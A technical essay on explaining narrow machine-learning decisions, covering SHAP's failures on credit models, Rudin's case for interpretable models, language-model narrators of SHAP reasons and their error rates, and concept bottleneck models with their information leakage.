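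These shares add up to the 50 points lost, which is much of the method's appeal, but the applicant can't use them to work out what would happen if she changed something. Removing the recent applications alone would recover 40 points, twice their share. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) point out in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* that SHAP folds such interactions into the scores of single inputs and never reports anything as unexplained. They prefer a breakdown with a remainder. A student's estimated chance of enrolling in college might be 0.31 = 0.23 + 0.09 − 0.02 + 0.01, where 0.23 is the average, 0.09 comes from strong mathematics, −0.02 from low family income, and 0.01 is left over.

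Shapley values can also take a lot of computation. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts a credit model's inputs into six groups, which requires $2^6 = 64$ runs of the model for each reference applicant. Twenty separate inputs would require over a million. General-purpose SHAP software therefore estimates the values, though a fast exact method exists for tree models.

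Exact values can still mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) demonstrates that an input with no bearing on a prediction can receive a larger share than one that matters, and that an input that matters can receive zero. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces such failures to a common version of the method that compares the applicant with an average over many people. The model's treatment of people quite unlike her can then distort her explanation. A made-up model with two inputs shows how:

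| Score | Guarantor | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 620 | 540 |
| Self-employed | 600 | 600 |

If the four groups are equally common, the average score is 590. A self-employed applicant with a guarantor scores 600 and misses the cut-off of 620. She would have passed if she had been employed, but losing the guarantor would not have changed the decision.

Considering her employment first raises the expected score from 590 to 600, a gain of 10. Considering the guarantor first raises it to 610, and her employment then lowers it to 600, a loss of 10. Employment's share is the average of these two effects, which is zero, and the guarantor's share is +10. The explanation therefore gives no weight to employment, the only input that could have changed the decision. This happens because the calculation includes the 540, a score that belongs to a group she isn't in. If the lender had compared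 her with a single approved applicant who was employed and had a guarantor, the method would have correctly attributed all 20 missing points to self-employment.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* uses comparisons with passing applicants, but warns that shares can add up perfectly even when the reference is poorly chosen. Grouping can also obscure the specific reason. If "revolving credit" gets the largest share, the lender still doesn't know whether to write that the applicant's utilisation or balance was too high, or that her limit was too low.

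Researchers built many of these examples to make the method fail, so the examples don't show how often it misleads real applicants. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, give some idea of how the method behaves on ordinary data. They trained a model that combines five others on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and explained it with both SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared eight of their top ten factors but only one of their top three, and the factor LIME ranked first was eleventh under SHAP.

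SHAP also ranked past defaults sixteenth out of seventeen factors. The model relied heavily on an internal loan grade that already reflected them. A refusal letter based on that ranking could describe the model accurately but leave out that an applicant's old default had counted against her.

A lender can avoid some of these problems by sending exact counterfactual statements alongside the approximate ranking.

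### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, developers should build models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would amount to a copy of it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the reader can't tell where. Rudin argues that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad habits and could do catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box, and says that most people never try to build anything else.

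The argument depends on how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared generalised additive models, which are interpretable, with neural networks on 430 tabular datasets. Neither was consistently better. Boosted trees are a harder test, since they generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a smaller comparison that included boosted trees, in which additive models achieved competitive accuracy across 20 datasets.

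Pratama and Tseng's loan data are less encouraging. They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Logistic regression scored 0.866 and their combined model 0.954. Among 6,517 test applicants, with each model at its own cut-off, logistic regression wrongly flagged 570 good borrowers and missed 473 defaulters. The combined model wrongly flagged 40 and missed 364. They write that lenders are unwilling to give up a margin like this.

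That is a serious but incomplete reply to Rudin. Pratama and Tseng did not test an additive model with curves, which might have closed part of the gap. Their results also show that complexity can bring little benefit. The combined model caught only six more defaulters than a random forest, a simpler black box that averages many decision trees.

A second reply is that some tasks need too many inputs for an additive model to be readable. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts carry the proceeds of fraud. Its boosted trees use 280 inputs, many of which measure the same quantity over different periods. Analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts, compared with 61% of those from the fixed rules it replaced. Here too, the comparison leaves out additive models, so it shows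 that boosted trees beat fixed rules but not that a black box was necessary.

Rudin's case seems strongest for tables with a modest number of meaningful columns, as in much of consumer credit. But the dispute is about which narrow model a lender should use. Whoever is right, the lender can compute reasons without handing the decision to a general-purpose model, so narrow models can supply reasons for decisions based on named inputs.

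### Narrator models

A template is enough for a letter with three reason codes. It works less well for the OCBC system, where an analyst would otherwise see a line such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34". A narrator can describe this as a sudden spike in incoming money compared with the account's longer history. The narrator's wording can't change the score, but it might still influence the analyst who decides what to do.

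Mayne and colleagues found that language models explain their own answers better than other models can. But the other models in that comparison had to work out the reasons for themselves, whereas a narrator receives the reasons as numbers and only has to report them correctly.

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind, *Explingo*, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One copy of GPT-4o, the narrator, receives a list of inputs, each with its value and SHAP contribution. For a house-price model, an entry might list the living area as 2,090 square feet with a contribution of +16,382. The narrator then writes that the living space raises the predicted price by about \$16,400. A second copy of GPT-4o grades the text for accuracy, completeness, fluency and length.

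Given only a bare instruction, the narrator got a perfect accuracy grade but wrote long, stiff prose. Five handwritten samples made the style much better but lowered the accuracy grade to 78% of the maximum. One handwritten sample and three that the software had generated and graded raised the grade to 95%. These figures depend on an imperfect grader. It agreed with people on 96% of 50 test cases but failed every narrative in one set about malicious PDF files, probably because the narratives used words like "larger" and the grader had no typical sizes for comparison.

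In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) ran a harder test. They took 100 cases with unfavourable outcomes from each of four datasets, covering credit, employment, school results and law school admission, and had five language models write a narrative for each case from its top three SHAP factors. Another language model extracted the claims from each narrative without seeing the right answers, and the researchers compared those claims with the original numbers. They counted a factor's direction as correct if the narrative presented a helpful factor as helpful or a harmful one as harmful.

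| Narrator | Input values correct | Directions correct | Directions correct, credit data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 60.5% |

If errors were independent, a narrator with the best figure, 98.6% of directions right, would still get at least one wrong in about 1 in 24 letters with three reasons. GPT-4o mini would get at least one wrong in nearly two-thirds of such letters.

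Most of the mistakes made the refusal sound more sensible than it was. In 86% of the cases where a narrative got the direction of a factor's effect wrong, it presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. Several factors in the old German credit data unexpectedly counted in an applicant's favour, such as having no checking account or having a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described such factors correctly.

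Some narratives also included invented reasons when the top factors didn't explain the prediction. For a third of the students the model had marked as likely to fail, all three top factors pointed towards passing. Some of the narratives for these students described people who had never failed a class as having "faced challenges in the past". In the employment data, GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced a person's real value with a false one. It wrote that employees who had received outside job offers had received few, and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

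These errors affect some groups more than others. One to five years of experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini usually presented it as a drawback. Women in the sample were more likely to have that much experience, so the narratives gave the correct direction of the most important factor for 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding sex and age from the narrator didn't fix this, because experience triggered the error. The two most accurate narrators showed no such gaps between groups, and Van den Bulck and colleagues expect accuracy to keep improving as models do.

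### Checking the prose against the numbers

A lender can catch a narrator's errors more easily than a self-explanation's, because the right answer is already in its computer, but someone has to check. Pratama and Tseng used Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, and told it to describe only the factors it was given. One applicant had an income of \$92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount, and the scoring model estimated a 94% risk of default. The narrative attributed the high risk to her age, her income and her plan to start a business, all of which had lowered the estimate. It omitted the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor.

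This was a single case, so it gives no error rate, but it does show that a careful prompt is not enough. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks:

- every factor in the text was among those supplied;
- every stated direction matches the sign of the number;
- the text mentions the largest factor.

If a narrative fails any of them, the lender sends a template letter instead. The checks would have stopped this one.

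Software can also send the errors back for correction. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a language model extracted each factor's rank, direction and value from a narrative. A simple rule compared these with the SHAP table, and the narrator then revised its text. The researchers started with 100 narratives from a DeepSeek model, chosen because they were the worst of four batches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the extraction and revision, the number containing errors fell from 30 to 6 after one round and to 3 after two. When the researchers added another model to smooth the prose, the ranking of factors got worse on four of the five datasets.

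Comparing by rule is a sounder design than Explingo's, which asks a language model for an overall grade. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites evidence that language models judge general qualities of a text much as people do but are weaker at verifying numbers. Extraction can still go wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues found errors in six of the 100 extractions they checked by hand.

All of these checks compare the text with the SHAP table, so they can't detect a fault in the table. A narrative that left out the self-employed applicant's employment would pass all of them.

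### How small a narrator can be

A narrator's size matters to the five-claim argument because a lender that adds a powerful general-purpose model only to write letters has still brought one in. Small narrators do badly without special training. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' test, the two small models were far less accurate than the others. Zhang and colleagues had evaluators grade three narrators on 20 confirmed money-mule alerts. For factual accuracy, a model with 120 billion parameters scored 4.20 out of 5, one with 80 billion 3.65, and one with 27 billion 2.55. The models came from different developers, so size may not explain the whole difference. All three sometimes exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten.

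A small model can explain counterfactuals much more accurately after training for that one job. Giorgi and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write sample explanations, then trained much smaller models to imitate them. They measured how often an explanation listed every changed input correctly. On census data about income, training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 5% to 98.8%, above the larger model's 86.5%. A half-billion-parameter model reached only 48.5% by itself, but 98% when the 3-billion-parameter model merged and corrected three of its drafts.

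The best result on a second dataset, about passengers on the *Titanic*, was only about 79%. The measure also covers a structured list that accompanies the prose, so a model could fill in the list correctly and still write a misleading paragraph. Some scores before training may have been near zero because the model didn't produce the list at all.

Pan and colleagues trained a model with about 2 billion parameters that runs on an ordinary laptop and takes up 3.6 gigabytes of disk space. On data about American high school students, 98.8% of its explanations passed an automatic audit. The model also learned to produce the original model's estimates, so it replaces the original in use and is not strictly a narrator. Still, the result suggests that a small model can write accurate prose about a short list of numbers.

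A small narrator also lets a lender keep its data in-house. The narrator needs to see at least part of the applicant's file, and using a large commercial model may mean sending that file to another company. Small models not trained for the task avoid this but make more errors. A lender that wants both privacy and accuracy will probably have to train its narrator, check every letter, or use a template, which has no parameters and can't reverse a sign.

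### Inputs without names

Everything so far relies on inputs that already have names. The lender's software can turn "−40, utilisation" into a sentence because someone labelled that column before the model used it. Images, audio and free text don't come with such labels.

Free text comes closest, because its parts are words. Suppose a lender's model reads a letter of reference that says the applicant "never missed a payment". A method that scores each word separately might count "missed" against the applicant, although the phrase is praise. In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note that word-by-word scores lose meaning that spans several words and take a great deal of computation for long texts. Their tool lets a user group words into larger units before computing the scores. That helps, but someone has to choose the units for each document, whereas a scorecard's columns are the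 same for everyone.

Audio inputs don't even include words that an explanation could cite. A common speech format records air pressure 16,000 times a second, so a model that checks a ten-second cough for signs of illness might receive 160,000 inputs. A reason code for any one of them would be as useless as one for a single pixel of an X-ray. Grouping the inputs shows which half-second mattered, but not which feature of the sound affected the result.

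SHAP can also score patches of an X-ray for a classifier, but a narrator would have to look at the X-ray itself to write "cloudy tissue in the lower left". Giorgi and colleagues mention a similar system for paintings, in which a language model puts an image classifier's heat maps into words. Because the language model supplies the words, a narrator could still write "cloudy tissue" if the X-ray classifier had reacted to a technician's marker in that corner. The lender's simple check would not work here, because no column in the data records whether the classifier used the tissue or the marker.

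## Concept bottleneck models and the general models that supply their concepts

A lender can give reasons for its decisions because its data comes in named columns. A concept bottleneck model similarly gives an image classifier scores for named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), and much of the later research has tested it on photographs of birds.

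### A scorecard for pictures

The model has two parts. A concept encoder $g$, usually a neural network, turns the image $x$ into a list of concept scores, typically between 0 and 1. A label predictor $f$ turns the scores into a label, so

$$y = f(g(x)).$$

The predictor is usually linear. For each possible label, it multiplies every concept score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It then outputs the label with the highest total.

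Suppose a model has to tell two sparrows apart using the concepts "striped chest" ($c_1$) and "brown crown" ($c_2$), with these totals:

$$\text{song sparrow} = 3c_1 + c_2, \qquad \text{chipping sparrow} = 2c_2.$$

A photograph shows a song sparrow with a branch across its chest. The encoder scores the photograph 0.2 for stripes and 0.9 for the crown. This gives totals of 1.5 for song sparrow and 1.8 for chipping sparrow, so the model labels the bird a chipping sparrow. A birdwatcher who can make out the stripes sets the stripes score to 1. The song sparrow total rises to 3.9 while the chipping sparrow total stays at 1.8, and the label changes to song sparrow. Researchers call this kind of correction an intervention.

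The weights and scores also provide reasons for an answer, much as a lender's scorecard does. The model answered "chipping sparrow" because of the brown crown and the near absence of stripes, and any stripe score above 0.3 would have reversed the answer. A hospital could give the same kind of explanation using "fluid around the lung". But only the second step can be inspected. The encoder is still a neural network, and the arithmetic doesn't explain why it scored the stripes at 0.2.

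Developers can train the two parts in three ways. They can train the predictor on the correct concept values, without involving the encoder. They can train the encoder first and then fit the predictor to its scores. Or they can train both together, so that the encoder also learns from mistakes in the final label.

### Who labels the concepts

An encoder normally learns to recognise a concept such as "striped chest" from images that people have labelled for that concept. The standard bird dataset, CUB, covers 200 species and 112 concepts, with about 6,000 images for training and validation. Labelling each image individually for every concept would take about 672,000 yes-or-no judgements, or more than 900 hours of work at five seconds each.

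The usual version of CUB avoids this by giving each species a single concept profile (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*). Every song sparrow is then labelled as having a striped chest, even if its chest isn't visible in the photo. A hospital couldn't do the same, because two patients with pneumonia can have different findings on their X-rays.

General-purpose models entered the design as a way to avoid this work. In two systems from 2023, Label-Free CBM and LaBo, the language model GPT-3 receives the names of the classes and proposes concepts for recognising them. CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well a text fits an image, then takes the expert's place. It turns the image into one list of numbers, $E_V(x)$, and the phrase $t_j$ into another, $E_T(t_j)$. The concept score measures how closely the two lists point in the same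 direction:

$$c_j = \frac{E_V(x) \cdot E_T(t_j)}{\lVert E_V(x) \rVert \, \lVert E_T(t_j) \rVert}.$$

General models can supply concepts without anyone having to look at the pictures, but some of the concepts make no sense. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) lists phrases that survived the filters in published bird models, including "loud, rasping voice", a mineral hardness of 10, and "a trackpad or mouse". No photograph shows a voice, but the model still computes a score for it and can use that score to choose a species.

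### Machine-supplied concepts against expert ones

Debole and colleagues wanted to know whether general-purpose models can replace expert labellers. They gave every system the experts' own list of concepts, so that bad phrases from a language model couldn't affect the result, and used three datasets:

- computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, with 42 concepts, where the model must detect a red pill;
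- photographs of celebrities, where the model must predict gender from 39 concepts such as "goatee" and "wearing lipstick";
- CUB, with its 112 concepts and 200 species.

They first compared labels from three general models with the experts' labels. The table gives each model's average precision (the share of its labels that were right), then its average recall (the share of the experts' labels that it found).

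| General model | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The general models did worst on the simplest pictures. Their training data surely included "red" and "cube", so Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial look of the scenes caused the poor results. If so, the models may also do poorly on X-rays, which look unlike most pictures on the internet too.

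The researchers then trained a bottleneck model on each kind of label. In the next table, the first number is the model's F1 score for predicting the final label, which combines precision and recall. The second measures the quality of its concepts.

| Model and source of concept labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model (experts) | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
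| Simple baseline (LLaVA-Phi3) | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo (CLIP) | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-Free CBM (CLIP) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Debole and colleagues define the concept scores as AUC, the measure Pratama and Tseng used for loan models, on which random guessing scores 0.5. Many of the scores are far below 0.5, which on the ordinary scale would mean that the models ranked examples without a concept above examples with it more often than not. Debole and colleagues may have rescaled the measure, but they don't mention doing so. The scores can be used to rank the models, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a model was right a quarter of the time.

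Even if the bird results are read only as a ranking, they are a problem for anyone who wants explanations. Label-Free CBM identified species almost as well as the expert-labelled model (0.68 against 0.69), but its concepts were far worse (0.25 against 0.91). Someone who checked only its answers would think the machine-generated labels had worked, even though its explanations would cite a striped chest on birds that have none. VLG-CBM did much better on bird concepts because Grounding DINO labelled them accurately, so machine labelling can work when the general model is good at the subject.

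LaBo did poorly on birds for a separate reason, which is that it was the only one of the five models that did not start from an image network already trained on CUB. The other models' earlier training on CUB helps explain how a model with bad concepts could still name the bird.

### How information gets past the concept names

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information that the concept's name does not cover. Suppose song sparrows and fox sparrows both have striped chests, and the encoder scores "striped chest" at 0.7 for every song sparrow and 0.9 for every fox sparrow. Both scores mean "striped", but the predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart, and a user who reads "striped chest: yes" would not know.

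Espinosa Zarlenga states this using mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the label $Y$ if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's representation of the concept and $C_i$ is its true value. A score can also leak information about a different concept, for instance if "striped chest" carries a trace of the wing colour.

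Training the two parts together encourages leakage, because the model's results improve when the encoder's scores carry extra information useful to the predictor. But leakage can occur without this incentive. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports a particularly bad case in models whose encoder ends in a linear step. Suppose an image network summarises each photograph as two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and $a$ alone separates two bird species. A developer adds the irrelevant concepts "handle", scored as $a + b$, and "record", scored as $a - b$. The predictor can recover $a$ by adding the two scores and halving the result, so it classifies the birds perfectly while explaining each answer in terms of handles and records.

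In general, if $z$ is the network's summary of the image, and the encoder and predictor multiply it by tables of weights $W_c$ and $W_f$, then

$$W_f W_c z = W z,$$

where $W$ is a single table. The two steps collapse into one, and with enough concepts their names stop mattering. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a proof that, for classes a linear classifier can separate, a number of random concepts on the order of the length of $z$ will preserve the separation with high probability.

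Tapli and colleagues confirmed the problem by experiment. On a set of images from 100 classes, linear bottleneck models exceeded 85% accuracy when their concepts were random strings of letters, and also when they were words from an encyclopedia article on Roman law. Label-Free CBM is one of the designs with this weakness.

Their remedy is a non-linear step inside the encoder that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the two tables no longer merge. Accuracy was then 85.5% with sensible concepts and about 25 points lower, or roughly 60%, with random strings. Guessing would score 1%, so a lot of information was still getting through. Tapli and colleagues accept that their improved models need further checks for leakage.

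The remedy also lost some accuracy compared with an ordinary linear classifier on the same image network, which reached 91.3%. With a stronger image network, the remedy reached 96.1% and the linear classifier 96.6%, which suggests that using named concepts need not reduce accuracy much when the underlying network is good.

### Measuring leakage

Debole and colleagues measured leakage by comparing each model's concept scores with the experts' values. They sorted the concepts from least to most closely related to the label. They then trained one simple classifier on the experts' values for the first concept and another on the model's scores for it, repeated this with the first two concepts, and so on up to all $k$ of them. If the model's scores predict the label better than the true values do, the surplus must come from something outside the concepts. The measure averages these surpluses and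 counts negative ones as zero:

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0),$$

where $\text{gap}_\ell$ is the surplus with the first $\ell$ concepts, and $Z$ scales the result so that it cannot exceed 1.

| Model | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model (experts) | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Simple baseline (LLaVA-Phi3) | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
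| Label-Free CBM | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Leakage occurred even with expert labels. On the face images, the standard model's scores for "big lips" and "bald" carried the most extra information about gender. Poor labels did not always increase leakage. Debole and colleagues conclude that models with machine-supplied concepts tend to be less interpretable than models with expert-labelled concepts, but leak about as much.

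The baseline may have scored 0.99 on faces because the prompt for LLaVA-Phi3 stated the image's correct class before asking whether each concept was present. A model told that a photograph shows a man might well answer "no" to lipstick without relying on the picture, and a bottleneck trained on those answers would learn to detect gender and label it as lipstick.

The tiny leakage values for birds are less reassuring than they look. Each species in CUB has its own concept profile, so a classifier given enough of the experts' concept values can identify every species, and a model's scores can hardly do better. Debole and colleagues also warn that a model that predicts labels poorly will show little leakage on this measure, whatever its concepts contain.

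*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a different test, which shuffles the concept values. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. Label-Free CBM still did much better, because its predictor infers the class from small differences between continuous scores. The paper's proposed alternative, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage.

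A low leakage score can even be a warning that a model isn't using its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, and the one with the leakage score closest to zero predicts the label directly from the image, so nothing leaks through its concept scores.

### Stopping the leaks

The strictest remedy is to round every concept score to yes or no and train the predictor separately, on the correct concept values. This removes differences such as 0.7 versus 0.9, but it also lowers accuracy considerably, because the predictor loses legitimate information about how certain each concept is.

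*Concept Flow Models* keeps the scores but splits the decision into a tree. An early branch might use a handful of concepts to separate seabirds from songbirds, and a later branch might use others to separate two sparrows. A few random concepts cannot make all these distinctions at once. If the concepts were meaningless, a tree with $m$ branching points would need about $m$ times as many of them as a flat model to preserve accuracy.

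People can also remove bad concepts by hand. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra address concepts from general-purpose models that are predictive only because of a coincidence in the data. For example, a certain background may usually accompany a certain bird. A user removes the suspect concepts, and the developer retrains the model not to rely on them. This improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of images in four datasets, including one of skin lesions. The method depends on someone spotting the coincidence, which is easier when the concept's name accurately describes what it detects.

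### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. His main reason is that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model cannot recognise reptiles reliably if nobody thought to include "scales". A leak-free model can only be fully accurate if the named concepts contain everything in the image that bears on the label, or

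$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0.$$

To show what happens otherwise, he trained models on CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. A strict model reached 47.6% accuracy, while a leaky one with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed values reached 73.3%.

Critics of leakage worry that interventions will misfire, since changing a score might also wipe out or distort whatever else it carries. Some leaky models did stop responding to corrections in his tests. He fixed this by adding a penalty during training. The training software fills in the correct concept values $c$, and penalises the model if it still gets the label wrong:

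$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_y$ is the ordinary penalty for a wrong label. This training encourages the model to respond to a concept's correct value and to keep the extra information elsewhere, where a correction won't disturb it. He calls leakage "benign" if it adds information the named concepts lack and stays separate from them. The 73.3% model, trained this way, identified its named concepts about as accurately as the strict model, and its labels became more accurate when a user corrected those concepts.

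It also seemed to use the concepts in a similar way. On average across species, the two models' predictors shared 4.3 of their five largest weights. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the new penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and still accept corrections, but weaker evidence that its explanations are complete. Large weights on named concepts don't rule out a large combined effect from 500 small ones, and the leaky model's extra 26 points of accuracy must have come from information that the 22 names don't cover. A statement that the model chose "song sparrow" because of a striped chest could be true and still omit the information that decided the prediction.

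Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are useful, and that a strict model with missing concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. This reply conflates the question of why the bird is a song sparrow with the question of why the predictor chose that label. The strict model can't fully explain the first, but its concept scores do account for the second. The Court of Justice's ruling on credit scores concerned the second question, since it requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". A photo-identification service that used a leaky bottleneck would struggle to give that account.

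He also sets aside the concern that leakage lets models exploit coincidences in the data. He considers it legitimate, but regards it as a general problem of neural networks. That is a fair account of where the problem comes from. But a named list of concepts is useful to a hospital partly because it should expose a model that relies on the technician's marker, and with 500 unnamed values that reliance could go unnoticed.

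### Deciding from a caption

The designs so far use general-purpose models to supply concepts and then decide from numbers. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, use text as the bottleneck. Their system works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, writes five descriptions of the image. Its prompt asks for visible features such as colour, shape and markings, and discourages it from naming the object.
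2. Software deletes any class names or broader category names that appear anyway.
3. A small language model, RoBERTa-base, receives each description and scores every possible label.
4. The system averages the five sets of scores and picks the highest.

The researchers used a version of Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they used an 8-billion-parameter version and three descriptions per image.

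The small model receives only the text, without the image or any hidden numerical features. This differs from asking a vision-language model for a label and a rationale together, because here the text is written first and the decision depends on it alone. To find which phrases mattered, the researchers delete them one at a time and measure how far the label's score drops.

The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of two systems that decide from image-based concept scores.

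| Dataset | Caption bottleneck | HybridCBM | Label-Free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 96.4 | 97.9 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 81.1 | 86.2 | 68.8 |
| CUB (birds) | 76.9 | 84.3 | 58.6 |
| Food-101 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 77.7 |
| Flowers-102 | 84.2 | 99.2 | 94.4 |
| ImageNet | 73.9 | 83.7 | 67.5 |

Cagliyan and colleagues caution that the comparison is rough because the systems use different image networks. Still, the pattern makes sense, since words are enough to identify a plate of food but lose detail that separates one flower from another. A radiologist's finding might depend on texture that is equally hard to describe.

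The researchers tested interventions on the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong in each of three datasets. They added one phrase to each description, chosen from the phrases most strongly associated with the correct class. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds, from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers.

This shows that the text controls the decision, but it is an easier test than the birdwatcher's correction. The birdwatcher fixed a wrong score, while the researchers used the correct answer to choose a helpful phrase, whether or not the photograph showed the feature it described. Even with that hint, the system misidentified nearly half of the difficult birds.

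The captions could mislead even though the paper describes the design as leakage-free. Qwen3-VL might recognise a song sparrow from its overall appearance and write "striped chest" because song sparrows have them, even if a branch hides the chest. Deleting the words "song sparrow" would not fix this. The caption would still show what the small model received, but it would not be a reliable description of the picture.

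### General models in training and in use

A caption bottleneck needs the general-purpose model for every decision. Other designs need one only during development.

| Design | What the general model does | What runs on each new image |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues' original | Nothing, since people label the concepts | Image network and linear predictor |
| Label-Free CBM on birds | GPT-3 proposes concepts and CLIP scores the training images | Image network and linear predictor |
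| LaBo | GPT-3 proposes concepts and CLIP scores all images | CLIP and linear predictor |
| Caption bottleneck | Qwen3-VL describes all images | Qwen3-VL and RoBERTa-base |

The last column matters most for the claim that explanation requirements bring general-purpose models into narrow tasks. A bird classifier trained on CLIP's labels contains no part of GPT-3 or CLIP and can output only concept scores and a species. It can pick up errors from those labels, but not GPT-3's ability to write computer code. LaBo is an intermediate case because it still uses CLIP, which can compare a picture with any phrase but doesn't write text.

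ResNet-18, an ordinary image network common in this research, has about 12 million parameters. RoBERTa-base has about 125 million, and the smaller Qwen3-VL has about 170 times as many as ResNet-18 and runs five times per image. Yet Tapli and colleagues reached 86.7% accuracy on the CUB bird dataset with a bottleneck built on ResNet-18, almost 10 points above the caption system. Their image network had already been trained on birds, whereas Qwen3-VL had no special training for the task, but a developer who needs a model for only one task can usually arrange such training.

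A developer can also use captions to discover concepts and then switch to a smaller model. Cagliyan and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's original concept list with the phrases that mattered most to their caption system. Limited to five effective concepts, VLG-CBM scored 76.3% on birds, compared with 75.8% with the original list, and came within one point of the full caption system.

Narrow image models can therefore give reasons in named concepts, in the best cases without a large drop in accuracy, so the claim that they cannot is too strong. It is still uncertain whether the names are right. Checking the final labels can't settle this, so a developer needs a sample of images with expert concept labels. Labelling a few hundred images would cost far less than labelling a whole training set, and would catch a model like the label-free one on birds.

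The evidence is thinnest for specialised tasks, where the problem is most serious. Birds and celebrities have visible, familiar features with established names, and general models have been trained on many examples of both. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that machine-made concept lists require concepts that people can express in words and a general model that understands them, and that specialised tasks may lack both.

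### Bottlenecks inside language models

A developer who has already chosen a language model can put the bottleneck inside it. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. For classifying text, its design is much like the bird model's. A lender's model might receive a letter of reference, score it for "pays on time" and "changes jobs often", and combine the scores with fixed weights. The scores act as named columns for the free text, which had none. Unlike the reasons in a self-explanation, the reasons this model gives come from the scores that produced the decision.

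Concept bottlenecks are harder to apply to text generation, because a short list of concepts such as "sport" or "negative tone" cannot determine whether the next word should be "the" or "a". The text-generating version therefore has an unnamed channel beside the named concepts, and extra training discourages that channel from carrying the same information as the concepts. A user can raise or lower a concept's score to steer what the model writes.

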